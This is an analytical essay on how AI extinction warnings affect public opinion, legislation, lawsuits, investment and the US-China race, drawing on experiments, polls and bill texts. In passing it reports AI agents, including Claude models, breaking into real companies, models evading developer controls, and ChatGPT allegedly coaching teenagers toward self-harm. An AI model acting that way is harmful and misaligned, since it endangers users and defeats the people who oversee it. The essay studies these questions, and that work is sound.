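Both sides could be right about different questions. If hospitals took ten years to adopt a model while AI companies used AI to build better AI in a runaway loop, Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about how slowly AI spreads through the economy, and the people warning about loss of control would still have good reason to worry.

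A company could test the first row more directly by giving one research group the same computing budget for two years and changing only the AI it works with. If each gain of the same size took less time than the one before, a shortage of chips would not be limiting the loop. METR could also repeat its assessment, but only a large change would be conclusive. Its 95% interval for Anthropic's pace ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, so a result of 2.3 in late 2027 would be consistent with either a steady pace or a rising one. A result of 4 would be much harder to reconcile with a steady pace.

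## How the warnings affect public opinion

Critics often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the University of Zurich political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim, which they call the distraction hypothesis, on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

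Warnings about superintelligence could draw concern away from problems such as biased hiring programs, or they could make people more worried about both. Attention is limited, and a newspaper that puts superintelligence on its front page has less room there for a story about biased hiring. But worry may not be limited in the same way. A man who hears about burglaries on his street might check the locks and forget about the faulty wiring, or he might start worrying about everything in the house.

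### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses and methods in advance. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups saw different content but similar writing.

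Participants then rated statements about AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely a problem was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked about likelihood and impact separately. They used all three questions in Study 3. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the average rating.

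| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

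Only the result in the first row remained statistically significant in both studies after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The headlines made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. An average rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up by one point and nobody else moving. In Study 3, which used a ten-point scale for the same question, the rise was only 0.31, which could be due to chance.

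If the distraction hypothesis were right, the other three rows should show drops. The only drop is 0.42 points, in Study 2. It may reflect a contrast effect, since biased software could seem less important to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity. After the correction, the drop narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance (p = 0.051), so it deserves a closer look.

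But it didn't replicate. Study 3 had 4,800 participants, compared with 3,000 in Study 2, and found a small rise instead. Working back from the reported p-value, the 95% confidence interval for that rise runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop of 0.42. Hoes and Gilardi also preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. If none of the headlines had had any effect, a 5% cutoff would still have produced about

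69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

false alarms without a correction. One possible escape for the hypothesis is that half the participants in Study 2 were British, while Study 3 was entirely American. If only the British had reacted, though, their ratings would have had to fall by about 0.84 points, a surprisingly large effect for five headlines.

The impact question is also imprecise. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, probably because they gave a high number to anything that sounded serious, not because they considered human extinction no more significant than misinformation or lost jobs. If so, the ratings leave little room to detect whether one risk makes another seem small.

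On the other two questions, people said AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and more likely to cause them. Their top concerns were still job losses, misinformation and bias, even when they had just read about extinction.

### What five headlines can't show

Each participant saw the headlines once, whereas people who followed the news in September 2026 met the same message many times over several weeks, from people they might have heard of. An effect too small to detect after five headlines could build up with that repetition. The control group is also a problem, because most participants had probably already come across warnings about AI by 2024. The experiments therefore measure the effect of a few more headlines, not how public opinion would look if nobody had ever issued a warning.

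The experiments also took place before AI agents had broken into real companies. Warnings may have more effect when people can connect them to something that has happened. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The samples were balanced for ideology and gender but not drawn at random from the population.

The biggest limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi measured concern among the public, and people can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else. Legislators and funders have limited time and money, so a month spent on a superintelligence bill or a dollar spent on extinction risk can't go to other problems. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that warnings of extinction make ordinary people stop caring about present harms, but they didn't test whether the warnings distract legislators or funders.

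### One evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning may have a larger effect. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin and questions from the audience. Kestin's role included raising counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the results for the 89 people whose two surveys they could match, about half of those who came.

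The mean estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by about 6 percentage points, to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from a few broad ranges, so it could only stay the same or jump to the next range.

Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The paper suggests that experts may have been better able to judge Kestin's counterarguments, but they may also have already heard the arguments. Field similarly found that short written warnings barely changed the views of AI experts.

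The evening is weak evidence about the wider public. The audience was self-selected and answered the second survey just after listening to a speaker with a view on the right answer. The study had no comparison group and no follow-up a month later. It also didn't ask about present harms, so it can't show whether the warnings distract people from them. But if newcomers do react most, each wave of warnings should have less effect than the last, because fewer people will be hearing the argument for the first time.

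### Concern without action

People who campaign for AI safety complain instead that extinction warnings don't get anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

The paper offers three psychological explanations:

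- People avoid reminders of their own death, and may respond to one by defending what they already believe.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them.
- They engage more with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

The message test can't confirm any of these explanations, because it shows which messages did badly but not why. A footnote in the paper discusses a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed a nuclear war and did affect public opinion, even though nuclear war is a very strong reminder of death. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that the threat was familiar, because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That's a reasonable answer, but it relies mostly on the third explanation and very little on the first. It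 also suggests that extinction messages could become more effective once AI has caused a disaster that people remember.

The team members are not neutral. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say openly that they want to mobilize the public to demand rules for AI. They also take the extinction risk seriously, so they had no reason to want the extinction message to fail, but they did have a reason to want another message to succeed, since the paper recommends a campaign strategy built on everyday concerns. The results of any test of this kind also depend on how well each message was written.

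While critics fear that talk of extinction will crowd out present harms (the distraction hypothesis), Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about present harms, partly because that could build support for rules that would also reduce the extreme risks. They point out that online searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Earlier extinction warnings, including the 2023 open letter, had produced no such rise.

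A poll by the online magazine The Argument also shows a gap between belief and action. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters said in late May and early June 2026 that AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves only about 2% who did both. So among those who expected extinction, roughly

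2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7%

treated AI as a top issue, about the same as among voters in general.

AI researchers showed a similar gap. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% but worried more about misinformation. The same explanations may apply to voters. One reader of the forum essay *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* compared such results to a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet European green parties saw no great surge in support.

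### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and found widespread concern. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The news site Politico commissioned a poll of 2,064 adults, conducted on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of them thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one.

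Those three groups add up to 63%, which Common Dreams reported under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). But someone can see a moderate risk of something, such as a recession, without being afraid of it.

Wording affects public opinion polls at least as much as it affected the surveys of AI researchers. Earlier in 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" rather than AI in particular, and 41% of respondents were concerned that a technology would end the human race.

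| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jain, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| YouGov, 2026 | They are concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

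Each poll in this table asked a different question, so the figures are not reliable evidence of a steep rise over the year. Calling extinction likely is a much stronger claim than saying one is somewhat concerned about it. Asking people how concerned they are may also nudge them toward saying they are concerned, as another reader of the forum essay pointed out about an earlier YouGov poll.

When pollsters asked people to compare AI risks, extinction by rogue AI usually wasn't their greatest fear. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Many AI researchers have the same priorities, according to ABC News. In YouGov's poll on technology, 84% were concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, about twice as many as were concerned about the end of the human race. Fear of rogue AI is still common.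 CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

People's answers about what to do also depend on the options they are given. When Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% wanted to stop the development of powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted to slow down. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Many of the people who chose a pause in Politico's poll might have settled for a slowdown if it had been an option.

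The September polls also suggest that people can take the warnings seriously without trusting those who give them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human deaths believe their own warnings, and only 26% called the warnings marketing. Someone who hears a chief executive say that the company's product might kill everyone, and then sees the company keep building it, can believe the warning and trust the executive less as a result.

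### Liberals and conservatives have moved apart

In 2023, American liberals and conservatives were about equally likely to worry about AI ending humanity. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that year. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

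Insiders' warnings alone can't explain this, because both groups could hear them. Something must have made liberals more receptive or conservatives less so. President Trump has played down the danger and opposed slowing AI development, and many voters are influenced by politicians they support. Liberals may also have come to dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In late 2024, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Attitudes have since shifted along party lines, and the share of all Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% to 30% by August 2026.

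Other polls show the same divide, but its size varies. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) describes an Economist poll of September 18–21 in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarizes a September 24–28 poll of 2,140 adults, in which 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. But similar shares of both parties wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

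If the subject becomes fully partisan, warnings might make liberals more worried and conservatives more dismissive. An average can hide these opposite effects. In an experiment with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, a rise of 0.9 points among liberals and a fall of 0.4 among conservatives would give an average rise of 0.25, the same as in Hoes and Gilardi's third study. A new experiment would therefore need to report results by ideology as well as overall.

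### Did the warnings cause the worry?

It is tempting to conclude that the warnings of September 2026 frightened the public. They may have done, but a poll that someone takes after a warning can't show that. Even with an identical poll from before the warning, the change between the two would combine several things:

observed change = effect of the warnings + existing trend + effect of other events + chance.

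Americans' concern that AI would end the human race was rising well before Coxon resigned. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 American adults polled by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned about this possibility. The share fell to 43% that November in another poll by YouGov (2023) and, MarketingProfs reports, to 36% in late 2024, but in 2025 YouGov found that it had been rising since March of that year. A May 2026 poll by YouGov (2026) for the Economist had also found that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, so the 64% who said so in late September don't represent a sudden change of mind.

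Other events could also have affected public opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, an Associated Press article (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), mentions Trump's opposition to a slowdown and the fights over data centers in the midterm campaigns. A truck driver told the reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. The attack on Hugging Face in July and the break-ins by Claude models are especially hard to separate from the warnings because they helped prompt them. Someone who became worried in September after reading an interview with Coxon about the attack might have become just as worried after reading about the attack alone.

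An older example shows how hard it is to tell what changed public opinion. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023. That period included both the open letter on extinction and the first months of news about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released just before the December poll. The share then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026, despite three more years of warnings. Perhaps people had already made up their minds, or perhaps the question is too general to show a change in one particular fear.

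Results that seem to show no effect call for the same caution. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). At the end of September the figure was 53%, a difference small enough to be chance. This is mildly reassuring for those who fear that extinction warnings distract people from everyday harms, since the loudest warnings so far didn't bring a collapse in concern about those harms. Worry about jobs has also grown, with 79% of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025 (Gallup, 2026). But two polls can't rule out the possibility that, without the warnings, concern about daily life would have kept climbing as it had the year before.

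A survey that was already under way when Coxon posted on September 8 would be much better evidence. Researchers could compare people who happened to answer on September 6 and 7 with people who answered on September 9 and 10. The trend would hardly matter over so few days, and Amodei's essay didn't appear until September 12. They would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points. That's a large survey, but YouGov asked 20,810 adults its extinction question on a single day in 2023.

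Even that comparison would measure only the public's reaction in the first few days. To test properly whether warnings distract people from other problems, researchers could show some participants real warnings every week for two months and then ask everyone to divide $100 of public money among problems such as biased decisions, job losses, engineered viruses and loss of control. Because the sum is fixed, participants could give more to loss of control only by giving less to something else, whereas a rating scale would let them give every problem a ten.

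## How the warnings affect companies and governments

Experiments on the public can't show what the warnings do to the people who write laws or run AI companies. Nature's editors made claims about exactly that in June 2023, four weeks after the open letter on extinction, in the editorial that told readers to stop talking about AI doomsday. The AI Now Institute, a New York organization that studies AI's effects on society, reproduces the key passage, which contains four claims:

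- The idea of AI as an all-powerful machine makes nations compete to develop it.
- It encourages people to invest in AI companies.
- It weakens the case for regulating those companies.
- It lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves other people out.

Amba Kak, the institute's director, told Nature that letters from technology leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". The editors added that a real arms race in military AI was already making a catastrophic conflict more likely.

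### Big bang, low bar

In a reply to the editorial, *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already accept many false alarms for this reason, because missing a heart attack is much worse than examining a healthy person.

Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

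The AI equivalent of a flight isn't clear. It could be one new model or one year of using all of them. The choice hardly matters, though, because the 5% chance of catastrophe that the median AI researcher gave in 2023 is 500,000 times as high as 1 in 10 million. One objection is that the principle could forbid almost anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster. Price answers, much as Bengio does, that the claimed probabilities here are far from tiny.

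Price's argument is a good reply to the editors' dismissal of "fearmongering narratives", but it doesn't answer their claims about the effects of those narratives. It also applies to those claims, because if talk of doomsday speeds up an arms race that could end in nuclear war, that is also a small chance of an enormous loss. The argument is therefore a reason to take both dangers seriously, and the only way to compare them is to look at what has happened since.

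### Do the warnings weaken the case for regulation?

In the United States, regulation generally did better when warnings were loud than when they were quiet, the opposite of what we would expect if the editors were right.

After the 2023 letter, existential risk was discussed in the White House and Downing Street, and the UK held an AI safety summit that November. By the Paris summit of early 2025, policymakers had moved on to other subjects, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025). That year President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight. Gizmodo reports that in December 2025 he also signed an order limiting what his administration called overly burdensome state rules. He didn't issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026, more than 16 months after revoking Biden's.

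Proposals for regulation multiplied when the warnings returned. In September 2026 the governor of California ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies, and the governor of Maryland announced a plan of his own. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently.

This comparison is rough because a new president took office in 2025, and by September 2026 legislators were reacting to AI agents that had broken into real companies as well as to warnings. Proposals are also not laws, and Congress had passed nothing comparable by mid-November. Still, the record offers little evidence that doomsday warnings make regulation less likely.

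Earlier statements by AI companies helped prompt Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar's plan to ban artificial superintelligence. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office quotes a promise by OpenAI to "halt further development" if its technology outgrew its ability to operate safely, and similar promises by Meta and Anthropic. The sponsors present their bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises. They announced the plan on September 3, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have prompted it.

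The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules. The Associated Press's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison and that several current employees of AI companies support the bill.

The bill's main weakness is its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines it to include any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection seems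 right, because a model that programs, translates and answers medical questions as well as most people could arguably qualify, and Casar describes today's models as too powerful to control properly. Congress could fix the wording, but using the term as loosely as people do in interviews is a serious problem in a criminal law.

The Associated Press said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses.

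### Anthropic's draft bill

A better case for the editors' suspicion is a bill that Anthropic drafted and showed to a small number of congressional offices. Politico published it on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes its terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
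- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
- Independent evaluators would examine the models. AI companies could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results.
- The law would override some state AI laws.

Many people who worry about AI were furious about Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argues that the draft might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

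Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and left out some things it would eventually like to see in law. Cimino said Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing development were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and argues that it is inadequate because a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would settle for.

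The word "imminent" doesn't suit the danger Anthropic's own staff describe. If evaluators concluded that a model had a 4% chance of killing everyone within two years, the expected death toll would be about 320 million, yet a court might well decide that the risk wasn't imminent. A near-certain and immediate risk of killing 51 people would qualify. Under Price's principle, the required probability should fall as the possible loss grows, but the draft sets the same standard for 51 deaths and 8 billion.

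The draft supports part of what Nature's editors feared, since a company known for its warnings was able to offer legislators a bill that suited it. But the warnings also made the bill harder to defend. Hashim points out that Anthropic itself admits the risks are growing, and many of the angriest critics were people who share the company's fears.

### Warnings as evidence in court

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The nonprofits accuse them of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems, and say the threat has forced the groups to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

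The plaintiffs cite remarks by the companies' own leaders as evidence. Amodei has given a 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", and Elon Musk said in 2023 that AI could lead to "civilization destruction". Such remarks could help to show that a company knew of a danger and carried on, but they are guesses and don't prove that the danger exists. The complaint also describes real cyberattacks, which are probably easier for a judge to assess than a probability of doom.

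State governments have brought cases that combine the fear that AI could end humanity with more familiar harms. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, then asked the judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI is aligned with human values.

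After Florida's September request, an OpenAI spokesman said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause is one of the few concrete changes in what a company does. It came after the attack on Hugging Face, the public warnings and Florida's request, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell which mattered most. A pause in training doesn't stop a company from selling models it has already trained, and OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

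The lawsuits could give company lawyers a good reason to tell staff to keep their estimates of the risk private, since a researcher's estimate could appear in a complaint against the employer. The public would then lose some of its most useful testimony, such as Evan Hubinger's.

### Do the warnings fuel a race?

Trump's response is the most important test of this claim, and it has involved China from the start. On September 13, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said he wanted to keep America's lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He also said that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI (ABC News, 2026,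 *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

Later that month he met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. His tone then softened. The Washington Examiner reported in October that he had set up an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Ten days later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

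Trump's main argument against regulation is a race with China, much as Nature's editors would have predicted. But he is unlikely to have got that argument from warnings he calls a hoax, and he revoked Biden's order long before the warnings of 2026.

A weaker version of the editors' claim is more plausible. People who warn about superintelligence claim that AI will be extremely powerful and that humans may not be able to control it. A leader who believes only the first claim has a strong reason to try to build superintelligence before rivals do.

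An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Two governments can each race or slow down. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth -100, and if both do the same thing, each has an even chance of winning. The chance of a catastrophe that hits both is 20% if both race, 12% if only one does and 5% if neither does. If a catastrophe happens, winning no longer matters. The table shows the average result for one government.

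| What this government does | What its rival does | Result if it thinks a catastrophe costs 1,000 | Result if it thinks a catastrophe costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | −50 | −100 |
| Races | Slows down | −32 | −152 |
| Slows down | Races | −208 | −328 |
| Races | Races | −200 | −400 |

A government that puts the loss at 1,000 does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If both governments reason this way, both race and each ends up with −200, although each would have had −50 if both had slowed down. A government that puts the loss at 2,000 does better by slowing down, even if its rival races. A warning could therefore stop a race if leaders fully believe it but leave the race running if they only half believe it.

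In the first case, the two governments could also escape by making an agreement that each could check. This is why Sam Altman, who publicly backed Amodei's call, said AI companies would need the government's help "for international coordination", and why Sanders and Casar's bill would make it US policy to seek such agreements. The warnings have produced proposals to end the race, but no government has accepted them so far.

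### Do the warnings attract investment?

Share prices slipped on the first trading day after Amodei's essay. ABC News attributes this to the prospect of slower data center construction, which would reduce demand for chips and building materials. The editors had predicted the opposite. But investors were reacting to proposals for slowing AI down, and a warning that AI might kill everyone could have a different effect.

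Shortly after Coxon's resignation, Axios reported that Anthropic's share sale could value the company at $2 trillion. The sale set a record, but the final valuation was a quarter lower. The warnings might have put some buyers off, or the $2 trillion figure might just have been optimistic.

The effect of warnings on share prices is hard to establish because a warning can push investors in both directions. It may make the companies look more valuable, as Gary Marcus argues, but it also makes strict rules more likely, which could put investors off. Interest rates, elections and the companies' sales also affect share prices. Trump thinks the companies' executives are bad at business. He asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Other critics see the warnings as marketing.

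A fairer test would compare how share prices moved at companies whose leaders warn of extinction and at rivals whose leaders don't, over the few days between Coxon's post and Amodei's call for a slowdown. But Anthropic's shares weren't trading yet. Researchers could try the comparison after the next prominent warning.

### What the debate leaves out

Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction didn't make ordinary people care less about present harms. Lennard (2026) focuses instead on executives in her Intercept article, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She argues that, whatever they really believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way for them to avoid dealing with data centers, military AI and their own enormous wealth. She finds it suspicious that they spoke up just as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing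 across party lines.

The timing has a simpler explanation, since Coxon's post had come only days earlier and the attack on Hugging Face less than two months before that. The warnings also don't seem to have made data centers more popular. Superville and Tang reported that same week that politicians of both parties were distancing themselves from the centers and many communities were trying to block them. But Amodei's essay contains no proposals on electricity prices, and executives who are asked about human extinction may get fewer questions about the water supply.

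In a second article on the subject, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball objects that people have let the AI industry set the terms of the debate, and that interviewers assume those who build the technology must know best. The autumn's events partly support this, since even the industry's opponents rely on its leaders as authorities. The plaintiffs in San Francisco quote Amodei and Musk, and Sanders cites what company leaders have admitted.

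However, the debate has broadened since 2023. Consumer and child-safety groups, state attorneys general and senators now play a large part in it, and Sanders attended an AI conference alongside Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

The usual answer to Lennard and Ball is that governments can deal with both kinds of harm. Price makes this argument, as did Brauner and Chan (2023) in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time. Some rules would serve both purposes. If companies had to let outsiders test a model before release, the testers could check whether it encourages teenagers to hurt themselves and whether it breaks out of its test environment. Requiring companies to publish serious incidents would help people who worry about either kind of harm. Gizmodo reports that an earlier bill from Sanders combined the two concerns. It would have halted new data centers until Congress both required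 government review of AI systems before release and protected electricity prices, the climate and jobs.

This answer only works for harms that testing can reveal. Safety tests don't lower electricity bills or stop armies from buying AI weapons. The two aims can also conflict. If the limits on pace that Amodei wants protected the leading companies' profits, they would strengthen Lennard's complaint about concentrated wealth. Legislators also have limited time, so Brookings advised them in 2025 to spend most of it on risks more urgent than extinction.

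### What happens when a prediction fails

That advice has held up poorly because it relied on a forecast. Brookings wrote in July 2025 that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. Sixteen months later, METR published its findings on the acceleration at Anthropic. A legislator who followed the advice would have lost more than a year of preparation.

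People who expect AI to advance quickly have also been wrong. Brookings notes that the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023.

Some current warnings include dates within the next few years, such as 2027 for the AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher and the end of the decade in Coxon's post. If those dates pass without the predicted events, opponents of regulation will quote them, and legislators who put political effort into the issue may be reluctant to do so again.

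How much credibility a forecaster should lose depends on what the forecast said. Paul Christiano put the risk of losing control within a year at 4%, so he thought it far more likely that this would not happen. The AI Futures Project should lose much more credibility if 2027 ends without the AI it forecast and companies haven't deliberately slowed down, because it will have been wrong about the event it considered most likely. But headlines seldom include the probability, so the public may treat both forecasts as failed predictions.

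A slowdown in AI development would make it even harder to judge whether the warnings were right. Before the year 2000, programmers spent years repairing software that couldn't handle the new date. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had never been real. If AI companies slow down and nothing terrible happens, some people will say that the warnings worked and others that they were a hoax, and it may be impossible to prove either claim.

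Legislators can write laws that take effect when AI reaches a specified capability, so that the laws don't depend on anyone's forecast of when that will happen. For example, a law could require outside review of every new model once AI is doing most of a company's research without human direction. The requirement would take effect in 2027 if the AI Futures Project is right and in 2040 if progress is slow. If AI never reaches that point, the law would cost companies almost nothing.
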